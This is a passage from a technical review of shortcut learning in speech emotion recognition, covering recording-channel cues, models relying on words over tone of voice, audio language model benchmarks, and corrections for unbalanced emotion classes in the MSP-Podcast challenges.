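Listeners labelled each utterance from the audio alone. They failed to agree on a label for 9.9% of the Zoom material by duration, compared with 9.3% of the studio material. Agreement among a few listeners is a crude measure, but it suggests that people could still hear the emotions over Zoom. The network had learned to detect signs of emotion in a form that was lost when the channel changed.

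That is a failure to generalise, but there is no sign that the network had been using the studio sound to choose an emotion. The actors performed every emotion in the same rooms, so the studio channel carried no information about the label unless the noise level or the leaking voices differed between emotions. Training a second network on some of the Zoom sessions and testing it on the others would show how much of the loss could be recovered with more suitable training data.

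### Fragility and reliance

The same reasoning applies to tests with added noise. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, for instance, mixed city noise into podcast clips at the same power as the speech and tested models trained on clean audio. If a model does worse in such a test, the noise has disturbed something it relies on, which could be a shortcut but could just as well be the pitch of the voice.

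Noise can also change the correct label. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) distinguishes noise that changes people's judgement of the emotion from noise that doesn't, and warns that mixing the two can lead to different conclusions about a model's robustness. For example, if listeners no longer hear anger in a noisy clip, a model is right to stop predicting it.

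Compression raises a similar problem. In a listening test for *OpenACE* (2024), people rated the quality of emotional speech compressed to 16 kilobits per second by several codecs. Their ratings differed significantly between emotions. A codec could therefore lower a classifier's score more for some emotions than for others, even if the classifier had never learned a channel cue. It could also create such a cue by leaving stronger artefacts in speech expressing some emotions than in speech expressing others.

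A classifier that relies on a channel cue should make errors in a predictable direction when the channel changes. Suppose that most of the angry clips in a training set came over the telephone and most of the neutral ones from a studio. If the classifier uses the telephone sound, then passing a neutral studio clip through a telephone codec should push its answer towards "anger". A classifier that is merely fragile would make more errors, but of whatever kind the distortion caused. Since the codec might make any voice sound harsher, and therefore angrier, the experimenter would also need a second classifier, trained on clips in which the telephone sound was equally common in both emotions. Only the first classifier should show the extra shift towards anger. Sahidullah and colleagues used the same logic when they planted artefacts in their anti-spoofing experiments, but nobody appears to have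 published an equivalent experiment for emotion.

One result is weak evidence in the other direction. *AffectCodec* (2026) presents a neural codec designed to preserve emotion. On MSP-IMPROV, a corpus of improvised scenes by twelve actors, emotion recognition worked better with the codec's output than with the original audio. *AffectCodec* suggests that the codec had suppressed channel differences and recording artefacts. If so, these had been hindering recognition, because removing cues that helped the classifier guess the label should have lowered its score on clips from the same corpus. But this explanation is a conjecture, and the codec did not beat the original audio on the other corpora.

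There is almost no direct evidence that emotion classifiers use the recording channel as a shortcut. There is good reason to suspect it in pooled corpora, where the proportion of each emotion differs between corpora and the channel can therefore help predict the label. In related experiments on depression, classifiers did respond to the channel. Within a single studio corpus, the suspicion rests on possible accidental differences in recording that no one has checked for.

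The THAI-SER studio recordings would allow a better test. Each actor wore a clip-on microphone about 20 centimetres from the mouth and sat half a metre from a larger condenser microphone, and both recorded the same performance at the same time. Researchers could train a classifier on one microphone's recordings and test it on both microphones' recordings of actors absent from training. Since the actor, words and emotion would be the same in both versions, any difference in scores would be due to the channel alone. Wongpithayadisai and colleagues did not report this comparison, which would measure fragility. To test for reliance, researchers could train a classifier on the clip-on version of the angry clips and the condenser version of the rest, then swap the microphones at test time.

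## The words spoken

If a classifier is supposed to recognise emotion from tone of voice alone, relying on words is a shortcut. If it may use any cue, learning what "hate" means is legitimate, but learning that one particular line in a corpus goes with the label "anger" is still a shortcut. For example, a rule about SAVEE's expense account question would work on a new SAVEE speaker but not on speakers outside the corpus.

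### Guessing from the scene

In IEMOCAP, scripted lines and improvised topics recur from one pair of actors to the next. For a speaker-independent split, a researcher might train a classifier on four pairs and test it on the fifth. No test speaker then appears in the training data, but the data still contain four other performances of the same plays and other angry conversations about lost luggage.

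In *Beyond the Labels*, Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues (2024) measured how well the scene alone predicts a clip's emotion. They assigned each clip the most common label for its scenario or play, without using its sound or words. They also trained a simple classifier on sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise a transcript's meaning. For comparison, they took the scores of three speech models from papers published in 2021 and 2022.

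| Basis of the prediction | UAR on four emotions |
|---|---|
| Scenario or play only | 0.62 |
| Whisper transcript | 0.61 |
| Human transcript | 0.61 |
| Speech, wav2vec 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Speech, HuBERT | 0.68 |
| Speech, three kinds of features combined | 0.71 |

Chance is 0.25, so guessing from the scene achieves 80% to 88% of the speech models' improvement over chance. Pepino and colleagues also reported two scores for wav2vec 2.0, and the one used here seems to be the more favorable, which relied on the test speakers' own statistics.

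These numbers show that a classifier can score high on IEMOCAP without being sensitive to tone, but they do not show what the speech models use. If two classifiers label shares $a$ and $b$ of the same clips correctly, the share that both get right can be anywhere from $a+b-1$ to the smaller of $a$ and $b$. For plain accuracies of 62% and 67%, that is 29% to 62% of the clips. At 29%, the speech model would be right on every clip that the scene guess gets wrong.

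Comparing the errors clip by clip also would not show whether a classifier uses the words or the voice. A furious passenger talking about luggage also sounds angry, so a classifier that used only the voice would still agree with a guess based on the scene for many clips.

Pešán and colleagues ran a more informative test on a different task, recognising cognitive load. The speakers in their corpus memorised letters while judging whether sentences made sense, and each utterance is labelled as low, medium or high memory load. The 1,800 utterances contain only 81 different sentences. Choosing the most common label for each sentence gave a UAR of 0.57 on the official test set, where chance is 0.33.

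The team then divided the corpus again so that no sentence appeared in both training and test. The score from guessing emotion by sentence alone fell to 0.33. A classifier built on HuBERT fell from 0.74 to 0.52, losing just over half of its margin above chance, and an older system without a pre-trained encoder fell from 0.64 to 0.51. Speakers could now appear in both training and test, which should have made the task easier, if anything. The test clips also changed, and a difference in their difficulty may explain part of the fall, but repeated sentences had probably contributed a good deal to the original scores.

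Pešán and colleagues did not repeat this for IEMOCAP, where it would be harder. A researcher would have to hold out both a pair of actors and a set of scenes, and removing the angriest scenes from training would also remove many of the examples of anger.

### Emotional words in a neutral voice

A more direct test keeps the words and removes the tone. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* uses a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on MSP-Podcast to predict arousal, valence and dominance. Software transcribed the test clips, and a synthetic voice with no intended emotion read the transcripts aloud.

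They scored the predictions with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). For predictions $x$ and ratings $y$, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}.$$

It equals 1 when every prediction matches its rating and 0 when the two are uncorrelated.

| Model | Speech | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
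|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | Original | 0.745 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Synthetic | 0.041 | 0.386 | 0.048 |
| Frozen encoder | Synthetic | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.024 |

The fine-tuned model kept much of its ability to predict valence, even though the transcripts had a word error rate of about 35%, but almost none of its ability to predict arousal or dominance. With the encoder frozen, the model did not respond to the words at all. The encoder must contain information about them, since it performs well in speech recognition, so this is another case in which a model encodes a cue without using it.

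Words and tone often agree, so the model might predict many of the same ratings from the voice alone. The share of the valence score that words account for therefore can't be calculated as 0.386/0.634, or 61%. The frozen model's score on the original speech could show how well a model does without words, but that figure is uncertain. The paper's table gives 0.592 for valence and 0.400 for dominance, which would mean that using words added very little. But the text describes fine-tuning as crucial for good valence predictions, which makes more sense if the two numbers were swapped.

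The researchers also synthesised sentences from templates such as "That was a dreadful flight". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average predicted valence was 0.395 with a negative adjective, 0.565 with a neutral one and 0.692 with a positive one. Adding a negation lowered the prediction for all three, even though "not dreadful" should score higher than "dreadful". Only the fall for neutral adjectives was statistically significant. In the training data, clips with more negations had slightly lower valence ratings (a correlation of −0.14). The model seems to have learned this pattern instead of how negation changes meaning, which is a shortcut even if the system is allowed to use words.

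### Eleven models compared

*Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues, 2023) includes this kind of probe in a larger framework, which applies 2,029 tests to eleven models, all trained on MSP-Podcast. The correctness tests compare predictions with labels, the robustness tests add disturbances such as noise, and the fairness tests compare groups of speakers or languages.

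One fairness test uses the airline sentences, translated from English into seven other languages and read by synthetic voices. For each language $l$ and sentiment $s$, it computes how far the sentiment shifts the average prediction, then subtracts the mean shift across all $L$ languages:

$$\text{score}_{l,s} = \text{shift}_{l,s} - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\text{shift}_{l_i,s}.$$

A model passes if this difference is small. A model that ignores words will pass, but so will one that relies on them equally in every language, so the pass rate does not measure that reliance. The shifts for English alone are more informative.

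| Model | Average valence CCC | Shift, negative words | Shift, positive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 0.51 | −0.12 | +0.13 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, varied English | 0.50 | −0.12 | +0.13 |
| HuBERT large | 0.49 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| data2vec | 0.47 | −0.15 | +0.16 |
| HuBERT base | 0.40 | −0.09 | +0.11 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 0.37 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 23 languages | 0.36 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
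| wav2vec 2.0 large, English audiobooks | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| XLS-R, 128 languages | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CNN14 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| AxLSTM | 0.14 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The four models with the best valence scores also respond most strongly to words. Overall model quality does not explain this well, because the first nine models have nearly the same CCC for arousal, between 0.60 and 0.64. However, the models also differ in their pre-training data and design, so this correlation does not show how much words contribute to the valence scores.

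Words also affected the models that predict emotion categories, which gave more "happiness" and less "sadness" for positive sentences. In three models, including one with the same pre-trained encoder as in the 2022 study, positive and negative words shifted predicted arousal and dominance in the same directions as valence. The earlier finding that words affect only valence therefore does not hold in general.

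Derington and colleagues describe reliance on text sentiment as a potential shortcut, but whether it is one for MSP-Podcast is debatable, because the people who rated the clips also heard the words. If someone says "my dog died" in a flat voice, a rater may well choose a low valence, and a model that does the same is predicting the label correctly. Because the labels depend partly on the words, even a high score on this corpus cannot show that a model recognizes emotion from tone alone.

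### LISTEN and its baselines

Audio language models are large language models that accept sound as input and answer questions about it. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, October 2025) introduced LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions that separates words from tone. It has four conditions: neutral words in varied tones, words and tone that agree, words and tone that conflict (sarcastic lines from television), and sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs. In the first three conditions, the models receive the transcript, the audio or both.

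A model that favours one answer can score above or below uniform guessing without using its input. Chen and colleagues therefore compare each score with the accuracy expected if the model gave the same mix of answers at random. If $p_i$ is the share of its answers that name emotion $i$, and $q_i$ the share of clips with that label, this baseline is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] = \sum_i p_i q_i.$$

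For example, if 20% of clips are neutral and 80% angry, and a model answers "neutral" 90% of the time, the baseline is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest overall average, with the baselines in brackets.

| Condition | Text only | Audio only | Text and audio | Always the most common label (audio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 96.6% (96.6%) | 34.9% (12.8%) | 41.7% (12.9%) | 16.9% |
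| Words and tone agree | 38.8% (15.7%) | 37.6% (16.9%) | 40.2% (14.3%) | 26.5% |
| Words and tone conflict | 31.8% (10.0%) | 36.9% (22.5%) | 42.6% (23.3%) | 39.0% |
| No words | – | 15.7% (9.3%) | – | 32.6% |

The 96.6% accuracy on neutral text is weak evidence that the model can recognize emotion. The correct answer is always "neutral", so accuracy and baseline both equal the share of "neutral" answers and cannot differ. The 34.9% accuracy from audio is 22 points above its baseline, so the model got some information from the voice. For sounds without words, the model beat its own baseline but scored less than half as high as a program that always gave the most common label.

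Chen and colleagues conclude that the models "transcribe" more than they listen. One of their reasons is that neutral words led the models to answer "neutral" even when the voice was emotional. Given only the audio, Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 43% of angry clips neutral. But the models also favoured "neutral" for sounds without any words, so it may be their default when they cannot identify an emotion. The set of neutral sentences is also not entirely neutral, since it draws on SAVEE as well as corpora such as RAVDESS.

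Adding a transcript to the same audio gives better evidence, because the sound stays fixed. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, labelled 38% of the angry clips correctly from audio alone but only 11% when it also had the neutral transcript, and its "neutral" answers rose from 48% to 76%. The written words pulled its answers away from the voice. The transcript had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy on the angry clips rose from 40% to 54%.

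### Newer audio models

Newer models can recognise strong acted emotion without help from the words. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) played strongly angry RAVDESS clips to eight models and asked whether the voice was neutral or frustrated. They also synthesised 353 spoken tasks in four versions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or mildly frustrated voice. They told the models to ignore the content and judge only the tone.

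| Model | Acted anger labelled "frustrated" | Mildly frustrated voice, neutral words | Effect of frustrated words (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.7% | 0.8% | +71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.0% | 1.1% | +75 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 95.8% | 1.6% | +62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 20.8% | 0.0% | +70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 72.6% | 0.0% | +41 |

The RAVDESS figures are not comparable with LISTEN's 34.9%, because choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among eight. RAVDESS is also public, so some models may have been trained on it. Even so, seven of the eight models detected most of the acted anger, which they could not have inferred from the words.

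When the words were neutral, each of the eight models labelled the mildly frustrated voice "frustrated" in at most 3.1% of clips. The vocal cue was subtle but audible. On short excerpts, ten human listeners chose "frustrated" for 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones. They were right 65.3% of the time overall, compared with 48% to 50% for the models.

Frustrated words had a far larger effect, even though the question was only about the voice. Using the words to answer such a question is a shortcut by any definition. The synthesiser may have made irritated sentences sound slightly irritated even when told to sound calm, but a change that small could hardly explain effects of 41 to 75 points in models that missed the deliberate change in tone.

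Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured how much sound contributes across a wider range of tasks. They subtracted a model's accuracy on a synthetic reading of the transcript from its accuracy on the original recording. On 30 tasks about properties such as speaker, emotion and scene, the difference was 27.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and averaged 9.8 points for 19 open models. These figures cover more than emotion, and part of the difference may come from the synthetic voice itself, but adding the recording to its transcript gave similar gains of 23.8 and 8.0 points.

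A model that follows the words may still contain information about the tone. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested four open audio models on recordings of the same speaker saying the same sentence with different emotions or intonation. In most cases the correct category could be read from the model's internal features, yet its answers reflected the voice less than they reflected a written description of the tone. Editing the features shifted the answers in the expected direction, which suggests that the information can influence the output but normally has too little weight.

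A low score on a benchmark such as LISTEN could reflect a fault in answering as well as reliance on the transcript. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) traces part of the problem to the last step, where a model turns its internal features into the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Sound-related information was still recoverable at that step, but the model did not map it to the correct letter.

These models are usually not trained on the emotion task, so their results do not apply directly to classifiers that are. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) evaluates encoders that such classifiers use, including HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper, and reports lower accuracy on a new corpus in which words and tone conflict than on three established corpora. The corpora also differ in other ways, so the lower accuracy alone cannot show how much the conflict mattered.

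Training on words can also make a model less sensitive to emotion. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes an audio model given extra training on spoken words paired with their transcripts. Its keyword-spotting accuracy rose by 76 points, while its emotion recognition score on RAVDESS fell from 0.348 to 0.211. Brief further training on CREMA-D, whose actors say the same 12 sentences in different emotions, raised the score to at least 0.508. The model evidently had the capacity to represent tone, but the training on words had not rewarded it for keeping that information.

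### Listeners use words too

One reply is that understanding words is a useful ability, since people do not judge emotion from tone alone. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) reviews experiments in which listeners automatically combined emotional words with emotional voices and could not fully ignore one when told to attend to the other. An assistant that disregarded "I'm terrified" because the speaker sounded calm would be less useful.

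The reply works for systems meant to recognise emotion by any means, but it does not justify how heavily current models weigh words. In the research that Jing and Laban review, tone often dominates when it conflicts with the words. In their own tests, audio models such as OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 were more likely to err, when given the audio, the more the words and voice disagreed. This held for acted, conversational and spontaneous speech.

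The difference matters most when people conceal what they feel. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had a synthetic caller authorise a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice. Four commercial voice systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs. When asked directly, three of the four could usually tell the frightened voice from the calm one, so those three failed in making the decision rather than in detecting the emotion. The test used only a few scripted scenarios, with five runs of each version.

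*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems on 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes what the system should do. To find out whether a system used the sound, Mangla measured how much it improved when given audio instead of a transcript, and compared this with the improvement of a pipeline that only reads transcripts. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 improved significantly more than the pipeline.

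On calls with emotional voices, the four leading systems scored 0.33 higher than the pipeline, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the scenario stated the relevant rule, but no higher when it left the rule implicit. The calls were synthetic, and people had checked only some of the clips. But the result suggests that a system's reliance on words can depend on its instructions, and that a test of emotion recognition should state whether the answer should come from the voice, the words or both.

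## Class frequencies and balanced test sets

Label frequencies can raise a classifier's score even though, unlike speaker, channel and words, they leave no trace in the recording. A classifier can ignore the audio and always predict the most common emotion. In the training data of the Odyssey 2024 challenge, a competition on MSP-Podcast, 47% of the usable clips are neutral. Organisers can remove the advantage of predicting the most common emotion by testing on equal numbers of clips per emotion, and researchers can correct for the frequencies during training. Neither step removes the correlation between an emotion and a particular speaker, corpus or script.

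### Scores without any audio

*MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024*, by one of the Odyssey entrants, gives the training counts after removing clips labelled "other" or without a winning label. Of the remaining 53,386 clips, 25,106 are neutral, 13,440 happy, 3,882 sad, 3,053 angry, 2,897 surprised, 2,443 contemptuous, 1,426 disgusted and 1,139 fearful.

On data with these frequencies, a program that labels every clip "neutral" is right for 25,106/53,386 = 47.0% of them. Its recall for neutral is 100% and its precision is 47.0%, so its F1 for neutral is 2 × 0.470/1.470 = 64.0%. The other seven emotions have an F1 of zero, so macro-F1 is 64.0/8 = 8.0%. On a test set with equal numbers of all eight emotions, accuracy and precision for neutral both fall to 12.5%, F1 for neutral falls to 22.2%, and macro-F1 falls to 2.8%.

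The table adds two kinds of random guessing.

| Strategy | Accuracy, training frequencies | Macro-F1, training frequencies | Accuracy, balanced test | Macro-F1, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 47.0% | 8.0% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| Guess in proportion to the training counts | 29.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Guess each emotion equally often | 12.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Macro-F1 never exceeds 12.5% here, and there is a general reason. Suppose a share $\pi_c$ of the clips has label $c$, and a program that ignores the audio gives that answer for a share $q_c$ of clips. Its precision for the class is then $\pi_c$ and its recall $q_c$, apart from random variation. As a harmonic mean, F1 is never greater than the ordinary average of the two, so with $K$ classes

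$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \frac{2q_c\pi_c}{q_c+\pi_c} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \frac{q_c+\pi_c}{2} = \frac{1}{K}.$$

Label frequencies alone can therefore greatly inflate accuracy, but they cannot lift macro-F1 above $1/K$.

Class frequencies still influence a classifier that uses the audio. Suppose a voice is five times as typical of fear as of neutral speech. With the Odyssey counts, the odds of fear against neutral are 5 × 1,139/25,106, or about 0.23, so a classifier trained to maximize accuracy should predict "neutral". The system in *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* shows the likely result. On the unbalanced development set, its accuracy was 52.2% and its F1 for neutral was 63.2%, but its F1 for fear was only 2.7%.

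### Four corrections

Let $N$ be the number of training clips, $N_c$ the number with label $c$, and $p_i$ the probability that the network gives to the correct label of clip $i$. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_i$.

Class weighting multiplies each clip's contribution by a weight that is larger for rare labels:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_{y_i}\log p_i, \qquad w_c = \frac{N}{K N_c}.$$

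With the Odyssey counts, the weight is 0.27 for a neutral clip and 5.86 for a fearful one, so one fearful clip counts as much as 22 neutral ones.

Focal loss reduces the influence of clips that the network already classifies confidently:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-p_i)^{\gamma}\log p_i.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, focal loss multiplies a clip's cross-entropy loss by 0.01 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and by 0.81 if that probability is 10%. The formula doesn't include class frequencies, so it helps rare emotions only if their clips tend to be difficult, and many researchers add class weights. Focal loss works best when difficult clips are labeled correctly. If raters disagreed about a clip and the winning label is doubtful, focal loss trains the network harder to reproduce that label.

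Resampling changes how often training uses each clip. To make every emotion equally frequent, one can draw clip $i$ with probability

$$P(\text{draw } i) = \frac{1}{K N_{y_i}}.$$

Resampling the clips to balance the classes has, on average, the same effect as class weighting. A simpler version discards clips until every class is as small as the rarest, which would leave 8 × 1,139 = 9,112 of the Odyssey clips. Repeating clips avoids that loss, but using each of the 1,139 fearful clips 22 times adds no new examples of fear, and a network may memorise the repeated clips.

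Logit adjustment can leave training alone and correct the answers afterwards. If $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for label $c$ before it converts scores into probabilities, the corrected answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \big[f_c(x) - \tau\log \pi_c\big],$$

where $\pi_c = N_c/N$ and $\tau$ is usually 1. This amounts to dividing each probability by the label's training frequency. Suppose a network gives a clip a 90% probability of being neutral and 10% of being fearful. Dividing by 0.470 and 0.0213 gives 1.9 and 4.7, so the answer changes to "fear", now with a probability of 71%.

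*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) derives this rule from Bayes' theorem. The probability of a label given a recording is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$, and dividing by the training frequency removes $P(y)$. The derivation requires the network's probabilities to be accurate. A network that assigns fear a probability of 10% when the true figure is 2% would produce many false alarms.

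All the corrections that rely on class frequencies also assume that

$$P_{\text{train}}(x \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x \mid y),$$

meaning that fearful clips in the test set sound like fearful clips in training and only their number has changed. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that rare classes strain this assumption, because a few examples do not cover the variety a classifier will meet later. New speakers and podcasts could strain it further. The assumption also covers irrelevant cues: if half of the fearful training clips came from one podcast, the corrected classifier would still treat that podcast's sound as a sign of fear.

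### The Odyssey 2024 challenge

Goncalves, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Odyssey 2024*, describe the challenge and its results. The organisers gave entrants unbalanced training and development sets and ranked their systems on 2,347 clips balanced across eight emotions. These clips came from 187 speakers who did not appear in the other sets. The organisers' own system, a fine-tuned WavLM encoder trained with class weights, scored 31.13% macro-F1.

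*1st Place Solution to Odyssey Emotion Recognition Challenge Task1* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning system, which reached a macro-F1 of 35.69% and an accuracy of 37.32%. The team trained seven models on audio and automatic transcripts, with different losses and audio encoders, and combined their predictions by voting. Four of the models differed only in the loss and the class weights. These are the four models' results on the development set, where 37% of the clips are neutral.

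| Loss | Class weights | Macro-F1 | UAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | 32.8% | 32.6% | 51.1% |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 33.8% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | No | 33.3% | 32.9% | 51.9% |
| Focal, γ = 2 | Yes | 34.2% | 35.6% | 45.7% |

The paper labels the UAR column "weighted accuracy" and the last column "unweighted accuracy", the reverse of the usual practice in SER. A footnote names the software functions, which makes clear what each column measures. Class weights helped rare emotions at the expense of common ones, but a reader who assumed the usual labels would conclude the opposite.

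Class weights raised macro-F1 by about one point and UAR by about three, but lowered accuracy by six or seven. The change in UAR is the better predictor of accuracy on a balanced test, where accuracy also weights every class equally. The complete system had a UAR of 36.6% on the development set, close to its accuracy of 37.3% on the balanced test.

Focal loss added about half a point to macro-F1, with or without class weights. Adding data for rare emotions did not reliably improve their recognition either. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* recounted the votes on clips without a winning label, leaving out raters who often disagreed with the majority. This increased the number of fearful training clips from 1,139 to 1,681. With the larger training set, macro-F1 rose from 33.2% to 33.6%, but F1 for fear fell from 6.4% to 2.7%.

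The differences between the top entries were small. The second and third teams scored 35.43% and 34.41%, and an accuracy of 37% on 2,347 clips has a margin of error of about two points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the task was hard for all the systems than that a particular correction for class frequencies was best.

### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

A second challenge used a later release of MSP-Podcast, with 84,260 training clips and 3,200 test clips, 400 for each of eight emotions. Of the training clips labelled with one of these emotions, about 45% were neutral, 26 times as many as were fearful. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems combining audio with text worked well.

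The winning system, MEDUSA (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), combined 14 models. It scored 43.16% macro-F1 and 43.19% accuracy, compared with a baseline macro-F1 of 32.93%. Each model first trained on all the data with the square root of the usual class weights, which reduced the ratio between the weights for fear and neutral from 26 to about 5. Training then continued on balanced subsets, with a new random selection each time.

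The team removed one part at a time from four of the models to see which parts mattered, testing on its own balanced subsets.

| Change | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 42.1% |
| One label per clip instead of the raters' votes | 38.9% |
| Simpler combination of audio and text | 39.6% |
| No mixing of training examples | 40.9% |
| No prediction of arousal, valence and dominance | 41.2% |
| No training on balanced subsets | 41.6% |

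Removing the balanced subsets lowered scores by only half a point on average, and one of the four models improved without them. But the first stage still used class weights, so the comparison does not show how the models would perform without any correction for class frequencies. The voting stage may contain a more important correction. Averaging the 14 models' probabilities gave 43.9%, while combining them with a linear layer trained on balanced data gave 47.2%. Such a layer can raise or lower its score for each emotion, much as logit adjustment does, although it can also learn to give some models more weight than others.

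The largest gain came from training on the raters' votes. If two raters chose happiness and one chose neutral, the target was two thirds happiness and one third neutral. This also let the team use about 20,000 clips without a winning label, so the gain may come from both better targets and more data.

Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, tried two ways of changing the mix of emotions in the training data. One joined a clip of a common emotion to a clip of a rare one and averaged their labels, while the other randomly ignored some votes for common emotions. Together, the two methods raised macro-F1 on the development set from 40.1% to 40.6%. The average precision for rare emotions rose more, from 0.301 to 0.328.

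*ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) compared three losses on four models. All three losses used class weights, and one, vector scaling, also included the offset from logit adjustment. The choice of loss changed macro-F1 by 1.5 to 4.5 points on balanced validation data. Focal loss was best for the two models that used only audio, and vector scaling was best for the two that received text.

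Their system scored 41.81% in the challenge, but one of its five models had not finished training by the deadline. When the organisers tested the completed system later, it scored 44.02%. On the team's validation data, the completed system had scored lower than the earlier one, 42.31% against 43.01%. With 3,200 test clips, the margin of error is about 1.7 points, so the completed system's lead of less than a point over MEDUSA may be due to chance. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language*, a thesis from March 2026, still lists 44.02% as the best result.

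### The same models on unbalanced and balanced data

Balancing a test set does not necessarily lower the score. Jon, Jin and colleagues (*MATER*, 2025) tested the same models on the Interspeech challenge's unbalanced development set and on balanced samples from it. They drew five samples with 326 clips per emotion and averaged the results.

| Model | Accuracy, unbalanced | Accuracy, balanced | Macro-F1, unbalanced | Macro-F1, balanced |
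|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM baseline | 44.9% | 39.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| HuBERT, one label per clip | 52.0% | 37.7% | 35.8% | 34.7% |
| HuBERT, raters' votes | 47.1% | 42.9% | 35.9% | 41.8% |
| Best audio and text model | 48.4% | 43.7% | 37.6% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell for every model. It fell most for the HuBERT model trained on single labels, which had evidently gained a lot from favouring common emotions. Macro-F1 rose by four to six points for the other three models.

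False alarms explain the rise. Suppose a classifier detects 40% of fearful clips and mistakes 5% of all other clips for fear. On a balanced eight-class test, 53% of its "fear" answers are correct, and its F1 for fear is 46%. With the same error rates but the Odyssey frequencies, other clips outnumber fearful ones so heavily that only 15% of its "fear" answers are correct, and its F1 is 22%.

A score on a balanced test set can make a system look more reliable than it would be in use, where fear may be rare. Logit adjustment can target any set of class frequencies, but the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021) notes that developers usually do not know the frequencies they will meet. They cannot take those frequencies from the unbalanced MSP-Podcast sets, because Busso and colleagues selected clips that were likely to be emotional.

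The effect of balance also makes later results on MSP-Podcast hard to compare with the challenge scores. *AdaLTM* (Lee, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a UAR of 38.94% and a macro-F1 of 35.20% on eight emotions, using 46,366 test clips rather than the balanced challenge set. Its macro-F1 is about nine points below the best challenge system's 44.02%, but the test clips differ, and the results above suggest that class frequencies alone could account for about half of such a gap.

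### Balanced overall but not within each corpus

A correction for class frequencies sees only the totals. In this example, the totals are equal, but the two corpora have different mixtures.

| | Angry | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Corpus B | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A program that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 50%. One that recognises the corpus and answers "angry" for corpus A and "neutral" for corpus B gets 160 of 200 clips right, so its accuracy, UAR and macro-F1 are all 80%. Class weighting does not help, because both classes already have a weight of 1. Resampling would leave the data unchanged, and logit adjustment would leave the answers unchanged. The same table could describe two speakers or two scripts instead of two corpora.

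More generally, let $c$ be a cue such as the corpus. Balancing the classes replaces $P(y)$ with $1/K$ but leaves $P(c \mid y)$ as it was, so that

$$P_{\text{balanced}}(y \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} P(c \mid y')}.$$

This equals $1/K$ for every label only if the cue is equally common in all of them. In the earlier pool of two corpora, with 50 and 10 angry clips out of 100 each, class weighting would leave the corpus-only AUC at 0.74. It would also raise the weighted share of angry clips in corpus A from 50% to 70%, making corpus A a sign of anger.

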